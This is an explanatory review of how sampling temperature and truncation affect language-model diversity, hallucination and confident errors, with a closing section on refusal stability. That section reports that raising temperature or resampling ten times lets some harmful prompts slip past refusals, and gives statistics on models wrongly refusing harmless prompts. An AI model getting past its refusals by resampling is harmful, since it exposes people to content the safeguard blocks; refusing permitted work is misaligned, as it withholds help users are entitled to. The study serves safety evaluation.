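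Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, showed GPT-4o-mini a few inputs and outputs, such as lists of numbers, and asked it to guess the rule and write it as a Python function. This task gives a cleaner measure of diversity in meaning, because two functions count as the same guess if they return the same outputs for the same inputs, however they are written. On problems the model failed to solve, 32 attempts at T = 1 contained only about eight different guesses.

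Variety grew as the temperature rose to 1.33. At 1.67 and 2, a substantial share of responses contained no usable function. Lee and colleagues therefore added top-p sampling at 0.95 for those two temperatures. This removed the unusable responses, but the number of different guesses stayed about the same as at 1.33. They suspect that top-p itself may have caused the plateau, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model couldn't produce more different guesses.

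Accuracy stopped improving even earlier, at T = 1. The test counted a problem as solved if one of the guesses fitted all the examples shown and then passed on new ones. Extra variety should help here, because wrong guesses carry little penalty. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.33 added different, readable guesses, but they were evidently not good enough to solve more problems.

### Why heat finds bad tokens along with good ones

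*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models, traces such results to the probabilities at each step. The problem is still easy to find in recent models. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile.

They call a token valid if at least one acceptable answer continues from it, and they distinguish two faults:

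- **Order miscalibration:** some invalid tokens have a higher probability than some valid ones. A rule that keeps only the most likely tokens must then either lose valid tokens or let in invalid ones.
- **Shape miscalibration:** the probabilities of valid tokens don't match the number of acceptable answers that each leads to. Usually a few valid tokens hold nearly everything.

In the three-group example, the order is perfect because all ten sensible tokens rank above the unsuitable ones. But the shape is poor if each of the ten leads to the same number of good answers, because one of them holds 86% of the probability at T = 1.

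To test how well a model ranks good tokens above bad ones, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced it to continue with a chosen token, let it finish by greedy decoding and had a judge model score the result. In one story that began with "In", the token ranked 201st led to a good story set in "Obsidian City", while the 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded". The 507th formed "Inebriated" and led to another good story. "Darth", ranked 35,007th, also led to a good one. In this example, no cutoff could keep all the good continuations without also keeping many bad ones.

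They repeated this for up to three tokens in a row. Even the best possible cutoff excluded valid continuations or included invalid ones, and the trade-off worsened with each additional token. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did only slightly better.

The losses multiply over a long text. If a strict cutoff discards 10% of the valid continuations at each of fifty positions, only about 0.5% of the valid answers remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if a cutoff must keep nearly all its answers valid, the share of valid answers it can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of such positions.

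The judge's labels probably overstate the disorder. The judge was instructed to be nitpicky, and a token counted as valid only if its scores were at least 9 out of 10. A story that opened with an inedible clock ticking backwards scored 8, so its first token counted as invalid. The judge also agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and wrong labels would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed.

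Another experiment avoids part of this difficulty by looking at the finished answers. The researchers sampled the first two tokens only from those the judge had approved, then let the model continue normally. They compared this with ordinary methods, each using its best combination of temperature and cutoff among those that kept at least 80% of answers valid. On a measure of diversity in meaning, sampling from approved tokens scored 0.40, top-k 0.33, min-p 0.29, and both top-p and plain temperature 0.25. The reported spreads, between 0.11 and 0.15, are as large as most of these gaps, so the ranking is only suggestive.

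The shape of the output distribution can be measured without a judge when a task has a known set of valid answers. One prompt asked for a random US state, and another asked for two, three or four random digits, sometimes with a condition on their sum. The researchers computed the exact probability of every valid answer at each temperature, and the total probability of all invalid answers. The models heavily favoured a few valid answers. Raising the temperature made the valid answers more evenly likely, but invalid answers took up much of the probability before the valid ones were close to equal.

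Suppose the two most likely tokens at each step are the only valid ones, and each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one before. At T = 1 the valid tokens have probabilities of 90% and 9%, which leaves 1% for invalid tokens. At T = 2 they have about 68% and 22%, which leaves 10%. An answer with ten such steps has 1,024 valid versions, and diversity here is the effective number of valid answers divided by 1,024.

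| Temperature | Answers that are valid | Diversity among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 2 | 35% | 24% |

Although the order is perfect in this example, plain temperature cannot give both high validity and high diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this holds whenever probabilities fall off geometrically, as they do here. As the required validity approaches 100%, diversity at least halves with every step that offers a real choice.

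The experiments also included an ideal cutoff, which is given the number of valid next tokens but not which ones they are. With Llama 3.1 8B, it gave perfect validity and perfect diversity on the US states task. The model had ranked every valid token above every invalid one, so the ordinary methods failed only because they cut the ranking in the wrong place. When digits could be chosen freely, the ideal cutoff often came close to perfect across four model families, but it fell clearly short when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

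Raising the temperature therefore helps more in tasks like naming a state, provided the program can find the right cutoff. In stories and tasks with constraints, some good continuations are mixed in with bad ones, so no cutoff can separate them. The paper does not establish how much of this comes from preference tuning and how much from earlier training.

### Where the text breaks down

Two papers that introduce truncation methods also report results at several temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces min-p, and *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) introduces a method with no setting to choose. The table combines their figures with those for the two GPT models. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The story scores are the share of comparisons in which a judge model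 rated the method above plain sampling at T = 1, adjusted for length.

| Model and task | Truncation | Last usable result | Breakdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, opinions | researchers varied only temperature | T = 1.2 | nonsense at 1.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python functions | none | T = 1.33 | many unusable at 1.67 | Lee and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | none | 18% correct at 1 | 0% at 1.5 | Nguyen and colleagues |
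| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | top-p 0.9 | 28% at 1 | 1% at 1.5 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | min-p 0.05 or 0.1 | 18% at 1.5 | 6% at 2, 0% at 3 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Mistral Large, GPQA | none | 29% at 1.5 | 20% at 2, 3% at 3 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Mistral Large, GPQA | min-p 0.05 or 0.1 | 27% at 2 | 23% at 3, 14% at 4 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, stories | top-p, default setting | 62% wins at 1 | 4% at 1.5 | Tan and colleagues |
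| Llama 2 7B, stories | min-p, default setting | 49% at 2 | none up to 2 | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, stories | p-less | 66% at 2 | none up to 2 | Tan and colleagues |

Most of these set-ups fail at a temperature between 1.2 and 2 when they use top-p or no truncation. The point of failure depends on the task as well as the model, because a single wrong token can ruin a calculation, while a multiple-choice question needs little more than a legible letter at the end. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and the limits may differ for current models.

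The GPQA scores also need care, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Mistral Large scored 38% at T = 0.5 but only just above 25% with min-p at T = 2. Min-p mainly kept the model's answers in a form that a program could mark. Mistral 7B scored close to 25% with min-p at every temperature from 0.7 to 3, so its apparent stability is almost no evidence of how well it reasons.

Different models can give opposite results at the same temperature on similar tasks. In a creative writing test by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenChat 3.5 without truncation did slightly better at T = 1.5 than at T = 1, with a 53% win rate. Llama 2 7B was already failing at T = 1.5, even with top-p. A safe upper limit for one model or piece of software may therefore be wrong for another. Very low temperatures can instead cause endless repetition.

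### How min-p moves the limit

Min-p's cutoff is a fraction f, usually 0.05 to 0.1, of the most likely token's probability. The program normally applies the temperature before the cutoff.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about rainbows in which the model must predict what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. At T = 1 the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3 this drops to 34.4%, with "sunlight" at 8.1% and "water" at 3.4%. With f = 0.1 the threshold is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with 81% and 19% after rescaling. Top-p would also keep "water" and many other words. In the middle of a fantasy story, where the most likely next word has a probability of only 11.9% at T = 3, the threshold falls to 1.2% and more words are kept.

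The method keeps a token if its score is within T · ln(1/f) of the top score. With f = 0.1, this limit is 2.3 at T = 1 and 6.9 at T = 3, so the method still admits more tokens as the temperature rises, and the text eventually breaks down. In the three-group example, the good alternatives enter at about T = 1.7 and the unsuitable tokens only at T = 8.7.

Below T = 1.7, however, min-p also removes the good alternatives and leaves only the top token. Adding it at T = 1 or 1.5 would reduce variety in this example.

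The result also depends on whether the program truncates before or after applying the temperature. If it truncates first, the permitted distance stays at 2.3 at any temperature. The text is then much less likely to break down, but raising the temperature can only even out the probabilities of the tokens that truncation kept at T = 1.

### How p-less sampling moves it further

P-less sampling also starts from the probabilities after heating, but it sets its threshold from the whole distribution:

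threshold = Σ_i p_i²

This sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. It is also the average probability of a sampled token, so the method keeps tokens that are at least as likely as the average draw. The most likely token always qualifies. If twelve tokens share the probability equally, the threshold is one twelfth and all of them stay. If two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the threshold is 90.5% and only the more likely one stays.

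P-less sampling is cautious. In the three-group example at T = 2, the threshold is 2.6% and each good alternative has a probability of only 2.0%, so the method always picks the top token, just like greedy decoding. At T = 3 the threshold drops to 0.01%, and all ten sensible tokens survive. The unsuitable tokens, at 0.001% each, do not, and they would not survive at any temperature, because the least likely group is always below average. Real vocabularies have no such clean gap between good and bad tokens, so some bad ones can get through.

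Tan and colleagues also found that raising the temperature can add little diversity. On a set of science questions, a diversity score based on repeated word sequences went from 0.63 at T = 0.5 to 0.64 at T = 2 with both p-less sampling and min-p. Top-p reached 1.00 at T = 2, but its accuracy fell as its diversity rose. Diversity with p-less sampling grew more clearly above T = 2.

The high scores for stories each came from one story per prompt for 100 prompts, and the judge compared single stories. A method that wrote nearly the same good story every time could therefore win just as often. The scores show that p-less sampling protects quality at T = 2, but not that it restores variety. Both methods keep text readable at higher temperatures, partly by discarding the variety that the user raised the temperature to get.

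### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, and that human raters preferred it. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-analysed their data and rejected the claim.

In the human study, 54 people rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The original analysis pooled all settings and found a significant advantage for min-p over top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with top-p and with untruncated sampling separately at each temperature. They used only the looser truncation settings, because the strict top-p value of 0.1 had lowered top-p's average. After correction for multiple testing, min-p was significantly better in one of twelve comparisons, for quality against untruncated sampling at T = 3.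 They also found that the first version of the paper had left out the scores for untruncated sampling, a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues later added them.

The ratings also show that raising the temperature added little diversity. With the looser setting, min-p's average diversity score was 7.7 out of 10 at T = 1, 8.0 at T = 2 and 7.7 at T = 3, with standard errors of about 0.2. Untruncated sampling scored 7.7, 7.6 and 7.4. Untruncated text still scored 6.8 for quality at T = 3, which is hard to reconcile with its collapse in other experiments and casts doubt on what the temperatures in this study meant. The software also applied temperature after truncation, which makes min-p safer but more limited.

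A second human study applied temperature first and used complete stories. Nguyen and colleagues say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p came out ahead only at higher temperatures, where it scored lower than it did at cooler ones. Someone who wanted the best and most varied stories would have chosen a lower temperature, where the methods were about equal.

The two sides also tested mathematics differently. Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on nine models, mostly in both base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried the same number of settings for each truncation method and compared the best scores. Min-p did no better than the others, apart from a small lead on 2 of 12 models in a rerun with a different prompt format. This comparison is useful for someone who can choose any temperature, but it gives little evidence about T = 1.5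 or 2, because the best scores may come from low temperatures, where Nguyen and colleagues agree that min-p and top-p perform alike.

The claims about fixed high temperatures are better supported. At T = 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18% of the GSM8K problems with min-p and under 1% with top-p, and Tan and colleagues found a similar gap in stories. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where overall performance is worse.

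Comparing the methods' diversity at equal quality is more useful for a user who wants variety. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, trying 20 settings for each method, and min-p generally did better than top-p on both accuracy and the diversity of correct answers. In the tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues that kept at least 80% of answers valid, min-p's lead over top-p was well within the spread of results, and top-k scored higher than both. The evidence supports min-p as protection for someone who has already chosen a high temperature, but it gives no strong reason to choose a high temperature.

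## Hallucination experiments: when temperature changes the rate of false statements

Readable text can still be false, and many developers lower the temperature to prevent this. For example, the bedside monitoring system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* runs its language model at T = 0.2 as one of four measures against hallucination. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, a study of GPT-4o, gives the usual reason, which is that settings such as 0.8 or 1 increase the risk of implausible answers. However, it also notes that a low setting may favour the most likely diagnoses and miss rare ones.

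Experiments between T = 0 and T = 1 give little support to the advice to reduce false statements by lowering the temperature. Many false statements are the model's most probable answers, and a lower temperature makes the model even more likely to produce them.

### Which errors depend on temperature

A low temperature prevents a false answer only if the model assigns a higher probability to a true one. Suppose the answer to a question is a single name, which the program picks in one step. The table shows how often it picks the right name for three made-up questions.

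| Model's probabilities at T = 1 | Greedy decoding | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name 95%, five false names 1% each | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| False name 45%, right name 40%, three other false names 5% each | 0% | 40% | 32% |
| False name 95%, right name 1%, four other false names 1% each | 0% | 1% | 7% |

When a model gives the right name a probability of 95%, every error comes from sampling, so greedy decoding removes the errors and a higher temperature brings them back. When the model gives a false name 95%, the error lies in the model, and greedy decoding repeats it every time. At T = 2, the model still outputs that false name 66% of the time, and the other false names together rise to 27%, gaining more than the right name does.

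The 45/40 question is a near tie, for which greedy decoding is the worst choice. Likewise, if a model gives an invented fact a slightly higher probability than "I don't know", greedy decoding produces the invented fact every time. A large set of questions will include sampling errors, stored errors and near ties, so lowering the temperature could raise or lower the average error rate.

### Early sweeps

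Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions from standard benchmarks at temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Accuracy did not change significantly between temperatures 0 and 1. Multiple choice is a mild test of hallucination, though, because the model selects from listed answers instead of generating its own.

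Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, came closer to testing invention. They gave models a reference text and a conversation, and told them to reply from the text without adding assumptions. A Llama 2 model they had trained as a judge then labelled each reply as hallucinated or not. As the temperature rose, the hallucination rate stayed low and fairly level at first, then climbed suddenly.

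Coherence also breaks down abruptly at high temperatures, which may explain part of the rise. The judge had only two labels, so it could not classify garbled replies separately. It also agreed with the reference labels on only 86% of test examples, and GPT-4 had produced many of those labels.

### Thirty-five models and invented entities

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) describes by far the largest of these tests. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and also wrote *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, which used the same method.

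The method uses a program to generate documents by filling in templates from a database of invented entities and facts. Every question has a known answer, so marking the replies doesn't require a judge model. Some questions are traps, which ask about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents or a detail that one document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

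All 35 models had open weights. Each answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also did so with 128,000 tokens, and 11 with 200,000. Roig ran every configuration eight times at each temperature (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). The study used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them in the documents the models read, while the models' answers totaled 1.1 billion tokens.

Roig ran some models on more than one type of chip, which made 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Overall accuracy was best at T = 0 in 54 of them (60%). The fabrication rate was lowest at T = 0 in 42 combinations and at a higher temperature in the other 48 (53%).

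Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The count doesn't establish this, because it compares the best of three higher temperatures with T = 0 alone. If temperature had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come first, T = 0 would come first in only 22 or 23 of the 90 cases, but it did so in 42. This comparison is rough, because the eight runs at T = 0 should be nearly identical. Averaging them therefore removes less random variation, which makes T = 0 more likely to finish either first or last by chance.

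The size of the effect is more informative. Roig lists fabrication rates for seven models at T = 0 on two types of chip, all with 32,000 tokens of documents. The last column gives each model's lowest rate at any temperature on any chip.

| Model | T = 0, Nvidia | T = 0, AMD | Lowest at any temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
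| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8% | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, 8-bit version | 25.3% | 24.3% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.9% | 28.6% | 26.5% |

The ideal temperature lowered the fabrication rate by about two percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and by one point or less for the other models, compared with the lower of the two T = 0 rates. Rates can differ this much even at the same temperature. At T = 0, Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one Nvidia server and 21.6% on another of the same type.

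On Nvidia chips, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose gradually from 6.4% to 8.4% as temperature increased. On AMD chips it was 14.4% at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.7, which Roig suspects was due to an older version of the software that ran the model. If so, the software version affected the rate more than temperature did.

The choice of model mattered far more than either. At 32,000 tokens, with each model at its best temperature, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% to 78%, with a median of about 25%. Longer documents again raised GLM 4.6's rate, from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000. A model could be good at finding facts and still fabricate often. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about a single document but made up answers to about half of the trap questions.

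Overall accuracy was similarly insensitive to temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures, whichever those were, was about two points. Roig later misdescribes this gap as the advantage of T = 0. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.1 405B, which varied by eight points.

### Runaway answers at T = 0

T = 0 had a clearer drawback with long documents. Models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The table gives the share of answers in which this happened for five of the worst-affected models.

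| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

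GLM 4.7 has the largest ratio, with runaway answers about 48 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1. The problem is worse in Llama 3.1 8B despite its much smaller ratio, because one in seven of its answers at T = 0 was useless.

Roig's explanation is that once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding cannot escape the loop, while random sampling eventually picks a token that breaks it. At 32,000 tokens most models hardly looped at any temperature, so looping is mainly a reason to avoid T = 0 with longer documents.

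Runaway answers are a different failure from false statements, so the two need to be measured separately. Roig suggests T = 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise between them. That seems reasonable for the open models in the study, but the study included no proprietary models and no temperatures above T = 1.

### False citations and planted details

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models without giving them documents to rely on. The models answered questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups, and had to cite sources. For the first three subjects, a judge model looked up sources for a sample of claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, it counted every answer that used a nonexistent package or function.

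They ran most models at T = 0 and repeated the test at other temperatures for two of them, without web search.

| Model and temperature | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, T = 0 | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | 64.6% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.7, T = 1 | 69.4% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
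| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | 46.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 25.2% | 59.6% |

Each model's average changed by no more than 0.4 points. Rates for individual subjects changed more, by almost five points for GLM-4.7 on law, but in no consistent direction. Research and medicine are weak tests because their rates were around 90%, which left little room for an increase. Law and programming rates had plenty of room to rise but showed no clear trend.

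These models were already making unsupported claims most of the time at T = 0, when sampling adds no randomness. Access to better information helped much more, with web search lowering the average for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a similar gain for a related clinical system, where compulsory web checks cut hallucinations from roughly 10% to 3% but made answers three to five times slower.

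In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models more often declined to answer when an artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. A model that avoids Roig's traps may therefore still make things up about little-known subjects.

An earlier clinical study also found no benefit from T = 0. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in clinical prompts and counted how often models accepted and elaborated on them. The preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), describes 5,400 answers from six models tested with default settings, with a cautionary prompt and at a temperature of 0.

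On average, models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of cases by default. The cautionary prompt lowered this to 44%, but setting T = 0 did not significantly reduce it. This fits the distinction between stored and sampling errors. If the most likely continuation accepts a false premise, greedy decoding will produce that continuation every time.

### How tuning makes false answers more certain

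*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied stored errors directly and attributed much of the models' certainty about them to tuning. The researchers asked five base models and their tuned versions 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding. About 12,500 questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest came from the trivia collection TriviaQA.

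They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show how often confident answers were right.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14-fold | 96% | 75% |
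| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35-fold | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16-fold | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10-fold | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20-fold | 96% | 77% |

The base models' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, while the tuned models were overconfident. Two annotators checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real errors, so faulty marking does not explain the increase.

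In Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 8B with public checkpoints, each stage of tuning increased the number of confident errors, from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Confident correct answers also became more common, so tuning made the models more certain in general, not only when they were wrong.

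The usual chat format explains part of the effect. In a separate comparison, tuned Mistral 7B made 26 times as many confident errors as its base version when prompted in the chat format, and 14 times as many when given a plain question-and-answer prompt. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree, although both show an increase. Tuned Qwen3 8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison, a 35-fold increase, but 924 in this one, a 10-fold increase.

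### What heating does to a confident error

Huang and colleagues tested whether a different temperature would help by taking 1,000 confident errors from the tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and sampling ten new answers to each question. The table shows how often the models repeated the false answer and how often they gave the right one.

| Temperature | Mistral, same false answer | Mistral, right answer | Qwen, same false answer | Qwen, right answer |
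|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, Mistral gave the same false name 68.4% of the time. At T = 1, its answers varied more and that name's share fell by 56 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 12 points.

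Even this small gain makes raising the temperature look more helpful than it is. The test included only questions that greedy decoding got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. The same temperature would introduce errors on questions that greedy decoding gets right, and the table does not include those errors.

The repetition rates are also lower than the definition of confidence implies. A three-token answer with an average token probability of 95% has a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, so sampling at T = 1 should repeat it at least that often. Some of the gap could be due to answers longer than three tokens, or to a stricter count, such as requiring all ten samples to agree. If the count was stricter, the errors are even more stable than they appear in the table.

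Huang and colleagues also examined how the models ranked the first token of the right answer when they made a confident error. It typically ranked fifth or sixth on TriviaQA questions. On PopQA questions, its median rank was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. The logit gap between the top-ranked token and the right one averaged about 10. A gap of that size gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the top-ranked token at T = 1, and about 150 to 1 at T = 2.

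Raising the temperature therefore makes the right token more likely, but it also makes the other tokens ranked near it more likely. Among the tokens ranked second to fifth, 27% in Mistral were punctuation or fragments of at most two characters, and 39% in Qwen were single characters. In some of the trivia errors, the model may have had the knowledge but misapplied it, in Kim and colleagues' terms. For the obscure subjects, the model probably never had the facts, and changing the temperature cannot add missing knowledge.

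### Why resampling doesn't expose these errors

Some error detectors sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning. This works poorly when a model keeps repeating the same false answer. Huang and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

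They also tried five fixes for the tuned Llama 3 8B, none of which required retraining. Sampling ten answers and taking a vote removed 6.8% of the confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers. The best method, which contrasts the model's final predictions with those of its earlier layers, removed 8.3%. A prompt telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% but lost about a third of the right answers. Omar and colleagues' cautionary prompt worked better, but it only had to make models less likely to accept a detail already in the input.

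Recalibrating the probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues did with T = 2.5 for multiple-choice questions, would lower the model's confidence in many of these errors to below the 95% threshold. The reported confidence would match accuracy more closely, but recalibration would not correct any of the greedy answers.

### Limiting certainty during training

Huang and colleagues therefore changed DPO itself. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly, however large its lead already is. Their version puts a ceiling on that lead:

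loss = −log σ(min(β · Δ, M))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one in log-probability, minus the same lead in the reference model. Once β · Δ reaches the ceiling M, training on that pair stops increasing the lead. M falls as the reference model's uncertainty grows, from 3.8 when it is certain to 1.4 when every token is equally likely. Training therefore pushes the model less toward certainty where the reference model was uncertain.

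They compared the two versions on Mistral 7B over ten passes through the same preference data.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Reduction | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

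The largest reduction, 35.3%, came after eight passes, which Huang and colleagues describe as a stress test. Most of it came from preventing errors that too much preference training would have added. The model had 1,615 confident errors before this training began, and with the ceiling that number fell by only 3.5% after eight passes and 8.4% after ten. In single-pass tests on four starting models, the ceiling reduced confident errors by 2.4% to 10.8% compared with ordinary DPO.

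## Refusal experiments: one sampled answer per prompt

Tuning can make a false answer so much more probable than the alternatives that raising the temperature rarely changes the output. Developers want refusals to be this stable, and most are. At T = 2, seven open models still refused, on average, 92% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. Between greedy decoding and T = 1, studies find small increases and decreases in refusal rates.

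These figures describe one sampled answer per prompt. The chance that at least one of ten answers breaks a refusal is much higher.

### Seven models at three temperatures

Howard and colleagues gave 2,650 prompts to open models from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama). The prompts came from three safety benchmarks: 2,000 from WildJailbreak, 450 from XSTest and 200 from JailbreakBench. According to the benchmarks' labels, a model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350, which test whether it refuses too readily.

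Each model answered every prompt ten times at each temperature, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Besides the three judge models, a program checked the answers for garbled text.

The table shows greedy-refusal preservation, averaged over the three benchmarks, and the truncation each model used.

| Model | Truncation | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% |
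| Qwen3.5 9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | p-less | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| Average | | 96.8% | 95.1% | 91.9% |

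At T = 2, the figures ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on JailbreakBench.

About 3% of refusals were already lost at T = 1, and another 5 percentage points were lost at T = 2. In Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.1, most of the loss came between T = 1.5 and T = 2, so a test that stopped at T = 1.5 would have made both models seem more likely to refuse than they were at T = 2.

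Larger models did not consistently keep more of their refusals. The largest model lost the most at T = 2, and the smallest Gemma kept more of its refusals than the next larger Gemma did with the same truncation.

### What a lost refusal means

A lost refusal is often not a harmful answer, partly because some of the original refusals were mistakes. By the benchmarks' labels, the seven models should have answered about 11% of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding, with shares ranging from 8% for Gemma 4 12B to 17% for Gemma 4 E2B.

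Preservation also counts changes in only one direction. Sampling can also turn a greedy answer into a refusal, which never raises the score. Howard and colleagues therefore also scored the answers against the benchmarks' labels. The next table pools their results over all 1,300 harmful and 1,350 harmless prompts. Garbled answers count as failures for both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, greedy | Harmful prompts refused, T = 2 | Harmless prompts answered, greedy | Harmless prompts answered, T = 2 |
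|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4% | 75.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.3% | 85.0% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.6% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 86.7% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79.2% | 78.3% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 76.0% | 93.4% | 91.8% |

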